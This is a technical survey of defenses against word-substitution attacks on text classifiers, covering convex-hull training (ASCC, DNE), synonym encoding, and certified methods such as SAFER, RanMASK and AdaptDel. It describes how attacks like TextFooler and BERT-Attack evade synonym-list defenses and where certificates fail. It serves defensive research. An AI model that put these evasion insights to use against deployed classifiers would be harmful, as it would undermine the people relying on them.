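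The difference is larger with real embeddings. The convex hull of a word and eight synonyms has at most eight dimensions, however many coordinates the vectors have, whereas a ball extends in all of them and a box usually does too. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) projected real word vectors onto two dimensions in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, the paper that introduced ASCC. On average, the hull covered 29.2% of the area of the smallest box that contained the synonyms and 8.4% of the area of the smallest ball. The gap would be much larger in the full space.

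A hull also suits gradient search, because the search can move smoothly between any two points without leaving the hull. The drawback is that almost none of the hull's points are words, so an attacker can't type them. For example, the point (2, 1.5), halfway between "film" and "movie", is in the hull but isn't a word.

### ASCC: searching for the worst mixture

ASCC replaces the embedding of each word x_i with a mixture:

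v̂(x_i) = Σ_j w_ij · v(s_ij), where w_ij ≥ 0 and Σ_j w_ij = 1

Here s_ij is the j-th word in the synonym set of x_i, which includes x_i itself, and v(s_ij) is its embedding. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on "film", "movie" and "picture" give the point (2, 1.5).

The inner search looks for the weights that do the most damage. An ordinary gradient step could make a weight negative or change the sum, and projecting the result back onto the hull would mean recomputing the hull's corners every time training moved the embeddings. Dong and colleagues avoid projection by computing the weights from unrestricted numbers ŵ_ij with the softmax function:

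w_ij = exp(ŵ_ij) / Σ_k exp(ŵ_ik)

The weights are positive and sum to 1 for any values of the ŵ_ij, so the mixture stays inside the hull. The search adjusts the ŵ_ij for ten iterations with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser.

Without a penalty, this search tends to find mixtures of several words. ASCC discourages these with an entropy term, H(w_i) = −Σ_j w_ij log w_ij, which is zero when one word has all the weight and largest when the words share it equally. For three words, equal weights give an entropy of 1.10, and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11. The search maximises damage minus a multiple of the average entropy, which steers it towards mixtures close to an actual word.

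The full training objective is

min_(θ,φ) E_(x,y) [ max_ŵ { −log p(y | v(x)) − (α/L) Σ_i H(w_i) + β · KL( p(· | v(x)) ‖ p(· | v̂(x)) ) } ]

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters, φ for the word embeddings and L for the number of words in the text. The term −log p(y | v(x)) is the ordinary loss on the unaltered text. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the class probabilities for the mixture are from those for the original text. Dong and colleagues set α to 10 and β to 4. The entropy term affects only the search, because it doesn't depend on θ or φ. The parameter update therefore teaches the model to classify the original text correctly and to give the worst mixture the same answer.

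The update also changes the synonyms' embeddings. The mixture is a weighted average of their vectors, so each vector receives a gradient in proportion to its weight. In ball-based training, the shift is a separate vector added to the original word's vector, so the synonyms' vectors receive no such update.

### ASCC's original results

Dong and colleagues took their synonym sets from Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues, as Jia and colleagues had done for their certified defense. The attacker and defender used the same sets, so no attack could leave the hull. The table shows results on IMDB in per cent, with accuracy under attack measured on 1,000 reviews. The genetic attack, also by Alzantot and colleagues, evolved a population of 60 altered texts for 40 rounds. An LSTM is a network that reads a text word by word, and a CNN is a convolutional network. "Gradient-chosen words" means training on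 real substitutes chosen using the gradient, and "box" is Jia and colleagues' method.

| Training | LSTM clean | LSTM genetic | LSTM PWWS | CNN clean | CNN genetic | CNN PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 87.2 | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Ball | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 | 84.5 | 36.7 | 46.2 |
| Gradient-chosen words | 83.2 | 72.5 | 66.7 | 80.3 | 51.2 | 74.1 |
| Box | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 69.5 |
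| ASCC | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 | 81.7 | 78.2 | 76.2 |

The ball did far worse under attack than the hull, although it reduced clean accuracy less. ASCC's lead over the box was large for the LSTM but only 3.2 points for the CNN under the genetic attack. The lead was smaller still on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There ASCC beat the box by about one point under the genetic attack and by three to five under PWWS, but its clean accuracy was slightly lower.

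ASCC reduced clean accuracy much more for BERT. On IMDB, BERT's clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%, while its accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%. The LSTM trained with ASCC did better on both measures, despite being the smaller model.

The entropy term helped most against PWWS. Without it, the CNN's accuracy on IMDB was 61.6% under PWWS and 75.1% under the genetic attack. With α at 10, these rose to 75.7% and 78.2%. Dong and colleagues call this the best setting, but raising α to 15 increased accuracy under PWWS to 78.3% and reduced it under the genetic attack to 76.1%.

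Much of ASCC's robustness seems to come from its embeddings. Dong and colleagues froze the vectors ASCC had produced and trained a new LSTM on them in the ordinary way. It scored 84.1% on clean text and 73.4% under the genetic attack, compared with 88.5% and 7.9% for an LSTM with frozen GloVe vectors, a widely used set of pretrained embeddings. The ASCC vectors, which had been learned with an LSTM, also helped a CNN, which reached 71.9% under attack, though its clean accuracy was only 78.5%. The vectors likely helped because ASCC had moved synonyms closer together, so a swap changed the network's input less.

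### DNE: random mixtures and synonyms of synonyms

DNE also mixes the vectors of a word and its synonyms, but it starts from random weights. It draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1:

(w_1, …, w_m) ~ Dir(a_1, …, a_m)

Each word has a parameter a_j, and its expected weight is a_j divided by the sum of all the parameters. If every parameter is 1, all mixtures are equally likely. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) explains that each draw picks a single word as the parameters approach zero, and approaches the plain average as they grow without limit. With small parameters, the draws therefore resemble real substitutions more closely.

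During training, DNE samples from a larger hull that also includes synonyms of synonyms, because it mixes vectors again when it classifies a new text. If an attacker has replaced "film" with "movie", DNE has only "movie" to work from and mixes its vector with those of its synonyms, some of which may not be on the list for "film". Without training on those words, the model would receive unfamiliar mixtures.

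*Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the method, sets the Dirichlet parameter to 1 for direct synonyms and 0.5 for synonyms of synonyms. Each synonym of a synonym therefore has half the expected weight of a direct synonym, but there may be enough of them to make their combined weight large. With nine words at 1 and twenty at 0.5, the twenty would together receive 53% of the weight on average.

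Training on each text takes three stages:

1. Replace every word's embedding with a random mixture from the expanded hull.
2. Adjust the weights in three gradient steps, each of which lowers the probability of the correct label.
3. Train the model to give the correct label to the sentences produced at every step, including the intermediate ones.

Like ASCC, DNE writes the weights as the softmax of unrestricted numbers, here called η, so the steps cannot leave the hull. The formula in both papers subtracts a multiple of the gradient's length from η. Taken literally, this would lower every entry by the same amount, and softmax would cancel the change. The intended step is presumably

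η ← η − ε · g / ‖g‖, where g = ∂ log p(y | x̃) / ∂η

Here x̃ is the mixed sentence and ε is the step size, which Zhou and colleagues set to 10.

To classify a new text, DNE makes 16 randomly mixed copies, this time from the ordinary hulls, and takes a weighted average of their class probabilities. A copy's weight is the sum, over the other classes, of (p_top − p_c)³, where p_top is the highest class probability and p_c is the probability of class c. With two classes, a copy with a top probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.512, which is 64 times the weight of a copy with a top probability of 0.6 (0.008).

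### DNE's original results

Zhou and colleagues used Alzantot's synonym lists, and in their main experiments the attacker and defender again shared these lists. They attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset with PWWS and with the genetic attack. The table shows their LSTM results in per cent. Here they ran the genetic attack without its usual language-model filter, which removes about 65% of the candidate words.

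| Training | IMDB clean | IMDB PWWS | IMDB genetic | AG News clean | AG News PWWS | AG News genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.6 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 92.2 | 48.8 | 11.9 |
| Adversarial examples | 85.6 | 35.4 | 32.0 | 92.4 | 85.4 | 78.8 |
| Box | 76.8 | 72.2 | 64.3 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 77.9 |
| Random synonyms | 88.5 | 71.5 | 35.5 | 92.1 | 81.4 | 51.9 |
| DNE | 87.5 | 84.0 | 82.8 | 92.0 | 91.2 | 89.4 |

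On AG News, DNE lost less than three points of accuracy under either attack and almost none on clean text. The IMDB result for the CNN was less striking. Compared with standard training, clean accuracy fell from 89.9% to 84.4%, while accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 0.1% to 77.8%. DNE also worked with BERT on SNLI, where clean accuracy fell from 90.5% to 90.1% and accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 19.9% to 62.7%.

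Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using a CNN trained on IMDB, to see how much each contributed. The complete method reached 75.4% accuracy under the genetic attack. Leaving out the synonyms of synonyms lowered this by 45.0 points, and leaving out the gradient steps lowered it by 34.6. Updating only the original word's embedding, instead of those of all its synonyms, lowered it by 12.8 points, and using one copy instead of 16 lowered it by 9.4. None of these changes lowered clean accuracy by more than half a point.

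Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the space between words matters by keeping the gradient steps but starting them from single words in the expanded set instead of mixtures. Accuracy was 75.8% under PWWS and 54.6% under the genetic attack. Starting from mixtures drawn evenly across the expanded hull raised these to 79.8% and 78.2%, with a loss of 2.6 points in clean accuracy. Training on the interior of the hull therefore helped against substitutions of real words, particularly under the genetic attack, which searches more thoroughly.

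Zhou and colleagues also tested DNE when the defender did not know how the attacker chose synonyms. They trained on Alzantot's lists and attacked with TextFooler, which builds its own. Averaged over the CNN and LSTM, DNE was 30.6 points more accurate than training on adversarial examples on AG News and 13.4 points more accurate on IMDB. They give no absolute accuracies, so the figures don't show how much robustness survived the change of list. Both lists also come from counter-fitted vectors, which are embeddings adjusted to keep synonyms close.

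### Synonym encoding and random substitution

*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes the synonym encoding method (SEM), which uses a synonym list without searching a convex hull. SEM replaces every word in a cluster of synonyms with the same word before the text reaches the classifier. If "film", "movie" and "picture" all become "film", swapping one for another does not change the classifier's input.

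SEM builds its clusters by going through the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word. It gives each uncoded word the code of its nearest coded synonym, or makes the word its own code if none of its synonyms has one, and then gives that code to the word's uncoded synonyms. The model trains normally on the encoded texts. Wang and colleagues attacked samples of 200 texts and built the synonym sets for all the methods from the same counter-fitted vectors. On IMDB, BERT with SEM scored 89.5% on clean text and 89.3% under each of three attacks. Undefended BERT scored 92.3% on clean text and 40.7% under PWWS. The CNN with SEM fell from 86.8% to 71.1% under PWWS, so some swaps evidently crossed from one cluster to another.

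Such crossings are hard to avoid, because two synonyms of the same word may not be synonyms of each other. "Film" may be close to "picture" and "picture" to "drawing", yet "film" and "drawing" are not synonyms. Dong and colleagues tried merging all words connected by any chain of synonyms. Accuracy on IMDB was then 71.3% both with and without an attack. No swap could change the model's input, but the model could no longer distinguish many words that it needed. SEM keeps its clusters smaller, which preserves clean accuracy but allows some swaps to change the input.

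Random substitution encoding (RSE) adds variation instead. In *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, Wang and Wang (2020) replace a random share of the words with random synonyms each time the model sees a training text, and do the same once to every text it classifies. On IMDB, their LSTM scored 87.0% on clean text and 82.2% under PWWS, compared with 88.8% and 26.3% without a defense. They don't say where the synonyms come from or whether attacker and defender share them.

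PWWS was the strongest attack that Wang and Wang used, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that it was too weak a test. Zhou and colleagues' "random synonyms" baseline also swaps words at random in training and at test time, though it swaps every word and averages 16 copies. Its accuracy on IMDB was 71.5% under PWWS but 35.5% under the genetic attack. The 2020 version of the DNE paper reported 37.7% and 8.1% for the same baseline, so the exact figures are uncertain. In both versions, though, accuracy was much lower under the genetic attack.

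### Replacements outside the hull

All four methods depend on a synonym list compiled before training. For a word with no listed synonyms, the hull is a single point, and training leaves that word as exposed as before.

Suppose the attacker replaces "film" with "flick", which lies at (7, 5) in the two-dimensional sketch and is not on the defender's list. The training objective never included that point as a version of "film". The model may still classify the text correctly, either because "flick" lies near the hull or because the model learned the word from ordinary training texts, but the method doesn't guarantee it. DNE offers some further protection because it mixes "flick" with that word's own listed synonyms. If these include "movie", the mixture moves back towards vectors covered in training. If "flick" has no entry, DNE can vary only the other words. SEM protects against the swap only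 if both words share a code.

Li and colleagues (2021) found that when the defender no longer had the attacker's synonym list, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News fell by 11 points for ASCC and 16 for DNE.

A longer synonym list would cover more replacements but also enlarge the region where the model has to give the same answer. In the 2020 DNE experiments on IMDB, with the parameter for direct synonyms fixed at 1, Zhou and colleagues raised the relative weight of synonyms of synonyms from 0.02 to 0.5. Accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 75.6% to 78.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.6%. With SEM, even accuracy under attack started to fall once the maximum distance between synonyms passed 0.5, because the clusters began to include words with different meanings.

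No fixed list can cover BERT-Attack's substitutions, because its candidates for the same word differ from one sentence to the next. For rare words, the attack also assembles replacements from word pieces, and the results may not appear in any thesaurus. Li and colleagues, who introduced the attack, give examples that include "highly recommend" becoming "inordinately recommend" and "some rooms have balconies" becoming "many rooms have balconies". "Some" and "many" fit the same place in a sentence but aren't synonyms, so a synonym list would not normally pair them.

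Some of these replacements lie outside the hull because they change the meaning. When Li and colleagues asked people to label the texts, agreement with the correct label fell from 91% for original IMDB reviews to 85% for altered ones. On MNLI, a task like SNLI with more varied texts, it fell from 90% to 70%. A low score against BERT-Attack therefore makes hull training look somewhat weaker than it is.

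Recent work has tried to reduce the model's sensitivity without listing substitutes during training. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) computes an upper limit on how fast each output of a network layer can change with each input, and adds the sum of these limits to the training loss. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) adds limits on the second derivatives, which describe how quickly that sensitivity changes. Neither penalty needs a synonym list, though a proof of robustness for a particular text still requires a stated set of substitutions. The two papers derive their limits for LSTMs, convolutional networks and a state-space model called S4, but not for BERT.

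## Randomized smoothing and certified guarantees: SAFER, RanMASK and their successors

The gradient searches in ASCC and DNE may overlook the most damaging mixtures of synonyms. Certified methods rely on proof instead. Groups led by Robin Jia and Po-Sen Huang published the first such methods for word substitution in 2019. Both used interval bound propagation, which calculates how much each number inside a network could change if an attacker chose freely from the synonym lists.

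### Interval bound propagation

The method starts from the smallest box around the vectors of a word and its synonyms. It then works through the network layer by layer, computing the lowest and highest value that each number could take. Suppose a layer computes the weighted sum Σ w_j x_j + b, and each x_j can be at most r_j away from a central value c_j. The sum then lies in the range

Σ w_j c_j + b ± Σ |w_j| r_j

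At the last layer, the proof succeeds if the lowest possible logit of the correct class is above the highest possible logit of every other class.

The ranges are often much too wide. In the earlier two-dimensional sketch, "film" was at (0, 0), "movie" at (4, 3) and "picture" at (3, 4). If a layer subtracts the second coordinate from the first, the three words give 0, 1 and −1. The box allows each coordinate to range from 0 to 4, so the computed range is −4 to 4, four times as wide as necessary. Later layers start from this range and usually widen it further.

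Each type of layer also needs its own rule for computing ranges, which ties the method to particular architectures. *SAFER* points out that the method needs one vector per word, which rules out models that read characters and models such as BERT that read word pieces. The excess width of the ranges also accumulates in a network as deep as BERT.

### SAFER: a vote over random copies

Mao Ye, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu avoided these problems with SAFER, a randomized smoothing method that does not use the network's internals. SAFER classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most common label. Its robustness proof depends only on those labels, so it applies to any classifier.

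SAFER uses two sets of words for each word x. The synonym set S_x contains x and the replacements that the attacker may use. Ye and colleagues fill it with words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to that of x. The perturbation set P_x contains the words that SAFER may substitute for x when it makes random copies of the input. To build this set, Ye and colleagues collect every word connected to x by a chain of synonyms and keep the 100 most similar to x, or all of them if there are fewer.

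For a text X with words x_1 to x_L, SAFER makes a copy Z by drawing each word independently and with equal probability from its perturbation set. The share of copies that the ordinary classifier f assigns to class c is

g(X, c) = P( f(Z) = c )

The smoothed classifier returns the class with the largest share.

If an attacker replaces "film" with "movie", SAFER draws that word from P_movie instead of P_film. The more these two sets overlap, the less the swap matters. SAFER measures the overlap for the worst synonym:

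q_x = min over x′ in S_x of |P_x ∩ P_x′| / |P_x|

If P_film and P_movie have 100 words each and share 98, the overlap for that swap is 0.98. When a chain of synonyms connects at most 100 words, they all have the same perturbation set, so the overlap is 1 and swapping one for another doesn't affect the vote.

### Why a large enough margin is proof

Suppose the attacker may change every word. Let y be the correct class and y_B the class with the next-largest share of votes. SAFER certifies the text if

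g(X, y) − g(X, y_B) > 2(1 − q_1 q_2 ⋯ q_L)

This follows from comparing random copies of the original text with random copies of the attacked text. At each position, a word drawn for the original also belongs to the attacked word's perturbation set with probability at least q_i. The draws are independent, so this holds at all positions at once with probability at least Q = q_1 q_2 ⋯ q_L. The same bound holds with the two texts swapped, because the theorem requires the two perturbation sets at each position to be the same size.

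The copies that could have come from either text are equally likely under both, so they contribute the same votes. Only the remaining copies can change the vote, and they make up at most 1 − Q of the total. In the worst case, the correct class loses 1 − Q of the vote and the runner-up gains as much, so the margin between them shrinks by at most 2(1 − Q).

In an invented example, a ten-word review has two possible labels. The correct label gets 0.9 of the vote and the other gets 0.1, so the margin is 0.8.

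| Overlap q for every word | Q = q^10 | Threshold 2(1 − Q) | Lowest possible share for the correct label | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.817 | 0.366 | 0.717 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.803 | 0.499 | No |

With an overlap of 0.95, the text narrowly fails certification, although there may be no successful attack. Ye and colleagues prove that the bound is as tight as possible without more information about the model, because some classifier with the same vote shares would lose the full amount the bound allows.

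Long texts require very high overlaps. The margin can never exceed 1, so Q must be above one half. For a 200-word review, this means the geometric mean of the overlaps must be above 0.9965. SAFER can reach this only because many words have an overlap of exactly 1. These words either have no listed synonyms or belong to a small group that shares one perturbation set. If the attacker may change only R words, the product includes only the R smallest overlaps.

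### Estimating the vote

Nobody can classify every possible copy, so Ye and colleagues draw 5,000 and count the labels. The observed margin may be too high by chance. They therefore subtract an allowance of

2 √( (ln(1/δ) + ln K) / 2n )

where n is the number of copies, K is the number of classes and δ is the accepted probability of error, which they set to 1%. With two classes and 5,000 copies, the allowance is 0.046. The review with an overlap of 0.98 passes easily, because 0.8 − 0.046 is still far above 0.366. With an overlap of 0.952, the threshold would be 0.777. The true margin of 0.8 would be sufficient, but 5,000 copies would be too few to show it.

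The certificate is statistical. The test has at most a 1% chance of certifying any given text that doesn't meet the condition.

### SAFER's certified results

Ye and colleagues tested SAFER on 1,250 IMDB reviews and 6,500 Amazon reviews, the latter with five possible labels, and allowed the attacker to change every word. They trained each classifier on randomly altered texts so that it would accurately classify the altered copies SAFER makes of each input.

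| Method and model | IMDB certified accuracy | Amazon certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (Huang's group), CNN | 78.74% | 12.36% |
| Interval bounds (Jia's group), CNN | 79.74% | 14.00% |
| SAFER, CNN | 81.16% | 24.92% |
| SAFER, character-level CNN | 82.03% | Not reported |
| SAFER, BERT | 87.35% | Not reported |

SAFER's lead of 1.4 points over interval bounds on IMDB could be due to chance, since each figure has a sampling error of about 1.1 points. Its lead on Amazon is too large to be due to chance, though it certified only a quarter of the reviews. SAFER's main advance was to make certification possible for BERT.

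Ye and colleagues attacked an ordinary BERT with TextFooler, which reduced its accuracy on IMDB from 91% to 20.1%. They conclude that SAFER's accuracy under the same attack must be at least 87.35%. This follows only if TextFooler has to choose its replacements from SAFER's synonym sets.

### When the attacker uses another list

Bouri and Saoud compared defenses for BERT on IMDB using TextFooler with its default settings, and so with its own list of substitute words. SAFER's accuracy was 93.5% on clean text but 9.5% under attack, slightly below the 10.3% of undefended BERT.

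These results are consistent with the proof, because TextFooler can use words that the certificate doesn't cover. SAFER's synonym sets require a cosine similarity of 0.8, whereas TextFooler accepts anything above 0.7 in a slightly different set of vectors. One uncovered word may be enough to remove the guarantee. Suppose an attacker replaces one word of the ten-word review with an unlisted word whose perturbation set shares no words with the original's. Q is then zero and the threshold is 2, but the margin can't exceed 1. Even if the two sets shared half their words and the other nine overlaps were 0.98, the threshold would be 1.17.

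Ye and colleagues leave such replacements to future work. They suggest adding a token for unknown words to every synonym set, but call this a naive solution.

A smaller gap between the proof and practice is that the proof concerns the exact vote over all possible copies, while a working system classifies a limited number of them. Suppose a certified text still has 52% of the vote for the correct one of two labels after an attack. A vote over 100 fresh copies would give the wrong label about 31% of the time, and an attacker who submitted the same text ten times would very probably get at least one error. With 5,000 copies, the error rate would fall to about 0.2%, but each classification would require 5,000 runs of the model. This matters mainly for texts with narrow margins. At the 71.7% guaranteed in the first row of the ten-word example, even 100 copies would almost never give the wrong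 label.

Sampling error probably explains little of the fall from 87% to 9.5%. The change of list is probably the main reason, though the two experiments may have used differently trained models.

### RanMASK: hiding words

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced RanMASK, which removed the need for a synonym list. RanMASK replaces a fixed share of a text's words with [MASK], the marker BERT's pretraining uses for hidden words. It classifies many copies of the text, with different words hidden in each, and takes a vote. If an attacker has changed only a few words, most copies will hide at least one of them, and many will hide them all.

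Suppose a text has h words, each copy leaves k of them visible, and the attacker changes d words. The probability that a copy shows at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When none of the changed words is visible, the copy is the same as it would have been without the attack. Only the remaining share Δ of the copies can change their votes. Let β be the share of those copies that the model classified correctly before the attack. The correct class can then lose at most βΔ of the total vote, so RanMASK certifies the text if

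p − βΔ > 0.5

where p is the correct class's share of the vote on the original text. In practice, p is a lower estimate from 5,000 copies, with 95% confidence.

The table applies this to a 44-word news item, the average length in AG News, with 90% of the words hidden, so each copy shows four words. One column uses the safest value of β, 1, and the other sets β equal to p, as Zeng and colleagues do.

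| Changed words | Δ | Vote share needed if β = 1 | Vote share needed if β = p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.591 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.254 | 0.754 | 0.670 |
| 5 | 0.394 | 0.894 | 0.825 |
| 6 | 0.456 | 0.956 | 0.920 |
| 7 | 0.513 | Impossible | Impossible |

Once the attacker changes seven words, more than half the copies show at least one of them, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify the prediction. The 2021 comparison allowed about twice as many changes.

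The journal version of the paper, by Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), reports certificates for RoBERTa on 1,000 texts from each dataset. On AG News, RanMASK hid 90% of the words and certified more than half of the texts against any change to five words, with a clean accuracy of 91.1%. On SST-2, it hid 70% of the words and certified more than half of the texts against any change to two words, with a clean accuracy of 83.3%.

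SST-2 texts are short, and their sentiment often depends on a few words. If "love" is masked, the remaining words may give no evidence of the sentiment. The certificate also covers any replacement, including "hate" for "love". A good sentiment classifier should change its prediction in that case, so robustness to every two-word change isn't entirely desirable for this task. Zeng and colleagues define an adversarial text as one that keeps its original meaning, but the formula doesn't use this condition.

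SAFER's guarantee covers attacks that change every word, but only to listed synonyms, while RanMASK's covers any replacement, even a misspelling, but only for a few words.

### A weak step in RanMASK's certificates

RanMASK's theorem is correct if β is the true value for the words that the attacker changes. Zeng and colleagues estimated β using 200 random sets of positions for each text and found that its average was very close to p, so they used p instead. But attackers look for the words that the prediction depends on rather than choosing positions at random, and the model is likely to be right more often than usual when those words are unmasked.

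This can produce a false certificate. Suppose a ten-word review has two possible labels and each copy shows two of its words. The word "superb" is visible in 20% of the copies, and the model classifies all of those correctly and 60% of the others, so p = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. With β set to 0.68, the maximum loss is calculated as 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.136. The correct label would then keep at least 0.544 of the vote, so RanMASK would certify the review against any one-word change.

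If the attacker replaces "superb" with a word that makes the model misclassify every copy containing it, the correct label keeps only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of the vote, and the prediction changes. The true β for this position is 1. Setting β to 1 for every text, as in the earlier image-classification method that inspired RanMASK, would make the proof valid, but some certificates would cover fewer words. The published figures for AG News and SST-2 are therefore best read as estimates that may be somewhat too high.

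RanMASK also did well against actual attacks in Zeng and colleagues' own tests. On AG News, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 15.8% to 55.1% when they counted the masked copies' votes, and to 42.7% when they averaged the copies' logits. To save time, they used 100 copies in these tests, compared with 5,000 for the certificates.

*MaskPure* (2024) describes a related method that fills in the masked words before classification. Its certificates on AG News were no larger than RanMASK's at the same masking rate. At a rate of 70%, both methods had a median certificate of two words, and clean accuracy was 93.1% for MaskPure and 94.5% for RanMASK.

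### Text-CRS: insertions, deletions and reordering

An attacker can also add, remove or rearrange words, which neither SAFER nor RanMASK covers. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) extended randomized smoothing to these changes in *Text-CRS*. They describe each attack as a change to the text's table of embeddings, to the order of its rows, or to both, and choose a type of random noise to suit it:

| Attack | Random noise in the copies |
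|---|---|
| Substitution | Replacement by synonyms, with closer ones more likely |
| Reordering | Random changes of word order |
| Insertion | Gaussian (bell-curve) noise added to the embeddings |
| Deletion | Random replacement of embeddings with zeros |

SAFER draws distant synonyms as often as close ones, which Zhang and colleagues argue is unrealistic and lowers certified accuracy. Their noise for substitution addresses this.

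For Gaussian noise, they build on a standard result from image classification. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two leading classes have vote shares p_A and p_B, the answer cannot change while the embeddings move by less than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. With vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 1.28σ.

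Zhang and colleagues tested Text-CRS with an LSTM and BERT on AG News, Amazon and IMDB. They report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% against five attacks, which they describe as a 64% improvement over earlier methods. Those methods had no certificates for insertion, deletion or reordering, so it is hard to tell from a single average how much Text-CRS improved on them for substitution.

A distance in embedding space is also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues call their certificates "practical" because each corresponds to a change in words, but Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *AdaptDel* that certificates of this type typically fail to cover even a single arbitrary edit. A certificate may cover the word an attack inserted but not every word the attack could have inserted.

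### AdaptDel: counting edits

Huang and colleagues instead count edits directly, including insertions, deletions and substitutions. Their method, AdaptDel, makes random copies by deleting tokens. If two texts differ by only a few edits, they still share most of their tokens in the same order. Deleting the rest turns both into the same shorter text, so random deletion alone can certify against all three kinds of edit.

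An earlier version of this approach deleted the same share of every text. AdaptDel deletes more of longer texts, which usually contain enough repetition for the model to cope. For a text of length |x|, the share deleted is

ψ = max( p_min, 1 − k/|x| )

The constant k is the average text length multiplied by (1 − p_min), where p_min is the minimum deletion rate. If the average is 200 tokens and p_min is 90%, k is 20. A 200-token text then loses 90% of its tokens and a 1,000-token text loses 98%, so each keeps about 20.

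If an attacker replaces ten tokens in the longer text, a copy made at the 98% deletion rate omits all ten with probability 0.98^10 = 0.82. At a fixed rate of 90%, the probability would be only 0.35. If the correct class received a vote share of 0.9 on the original text at either rate, its share after the attack would be guaranteed to be at least 0.72 at the 98% rate, but only 0.25 at the 90% rate. Insertions and deletions make the proof harder because they also change the text's length, and with it the deletion rate. Huang and colleagues derive a bound that accounts for the rates before and after the edit.

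The AdaptDel experiments used RoBERTa on Yelp and IMDB reviews, spam emails and unreliable news. Compared with RanMASK and the fixed-rate method, AdaptDel and a tuned version of it increased the average number of certified edits by more than 50%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2%.

The paper also reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That corresponds to only about five more edits, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a 200-token text, each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by more than a million. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that edit distance is only a proxy for similarity of meaning. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning in one edit, while a faithful paraphrase may need twenty.

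### CluCERT: certificates for a large language model

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5 in *CluCERT*. The method uses a language model to rank the words of a text by importance and keeps only the most important ones. It then makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text, replacing randomly chosen words with synonyms. It converts each copy to a vector, groups similar vectors and discards every copy outside the largest group. ChatGPT-3.5 classifies the remaining copies, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

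The table shows the average number of word changes that each method certified. GSM8K is a set of school-level mathematics problems, and SelfDenoise is an earlier method that has a language model fill in hidden words. All three methods worked on the shortened texts.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

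These may not be real guarantees, because they only cover changes to the shortened text. A real attacker changes the full text, which may change which words the method keeps.

CluCERT's proof also has a gap. Like RanMASK's, it assumes that the attack does not affect a copy in which the method has replaced every changed word. This is true for RanMASK because its marker is the same whatever word it hides. But CluCERT replaces a word with one of that word's synonyms, so if the attacker has changed "thoughtful" to "polite", CluCERT chooses from the synonyms of "polite" and may produce a different copy. SAFER accounts for this by measuring how much the two sets of replacements overlap, but CluCERT's proof includes no such term.

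Another problem is that the bound applies to the vote over all copies, but CluCERT discards those outside the largest group, and an attack might change which group is largest. The figures may still be useful for comparing methods, but they don't prove that ChatGPT-3.5 would resist that many substitutions.

### Growth bounds

The sensitivity limits that Bouri and Saoud penalise during training can also bound the effect of an attack. Their Growth Bound Matrix M holds these limits, with one entry, M_ij, for each output i and input j. If an attack moves each input j by δ_j, then

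|F_i(x′) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|

For example, suppose the output changes by at most 0.1 per unit change in one input and 0.2 per unit change in another. If those inputs move by 0.5 and 0.3, the output can change by at most 0.11. If F included the whole classifier, the prediction would be safe whenever the possible change in output was too small for another class to overtake the correct one.

However, the matrix doesn't always cover the whole classifier. For an LSTM, Bouri and Saoud derive it for a single step, but a changed word can affect many later steps. When they use BERT to produce the embeddings, the matrix covers only the layers after BERT. Changing one word can alter the vectors BERT gives to all the others, and the matrix doesn't bound these changes.

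Their paper nevertheless reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB. Its results table gives this as the accuracy under one attack, a particle swarm search. The same LSTM scored 76.8% under PWWS, so at most 76.8% of texts could be certified against both attacks. The 84.3% figure shows that the training helped against a particular search, which is a weaker claim than certification.

Bouri and colleagues say that their additional limits on second derivatives tighten the guarantees, but for a given network their formula loosens them. The first-order limits in M already hold everywhere, so the inequality above is valid without a second-order term, and adding a positive one can only widen the permitted range. Penalising second derivatives during training may still produce a more robust network, but the evidence for this is also doubtful.

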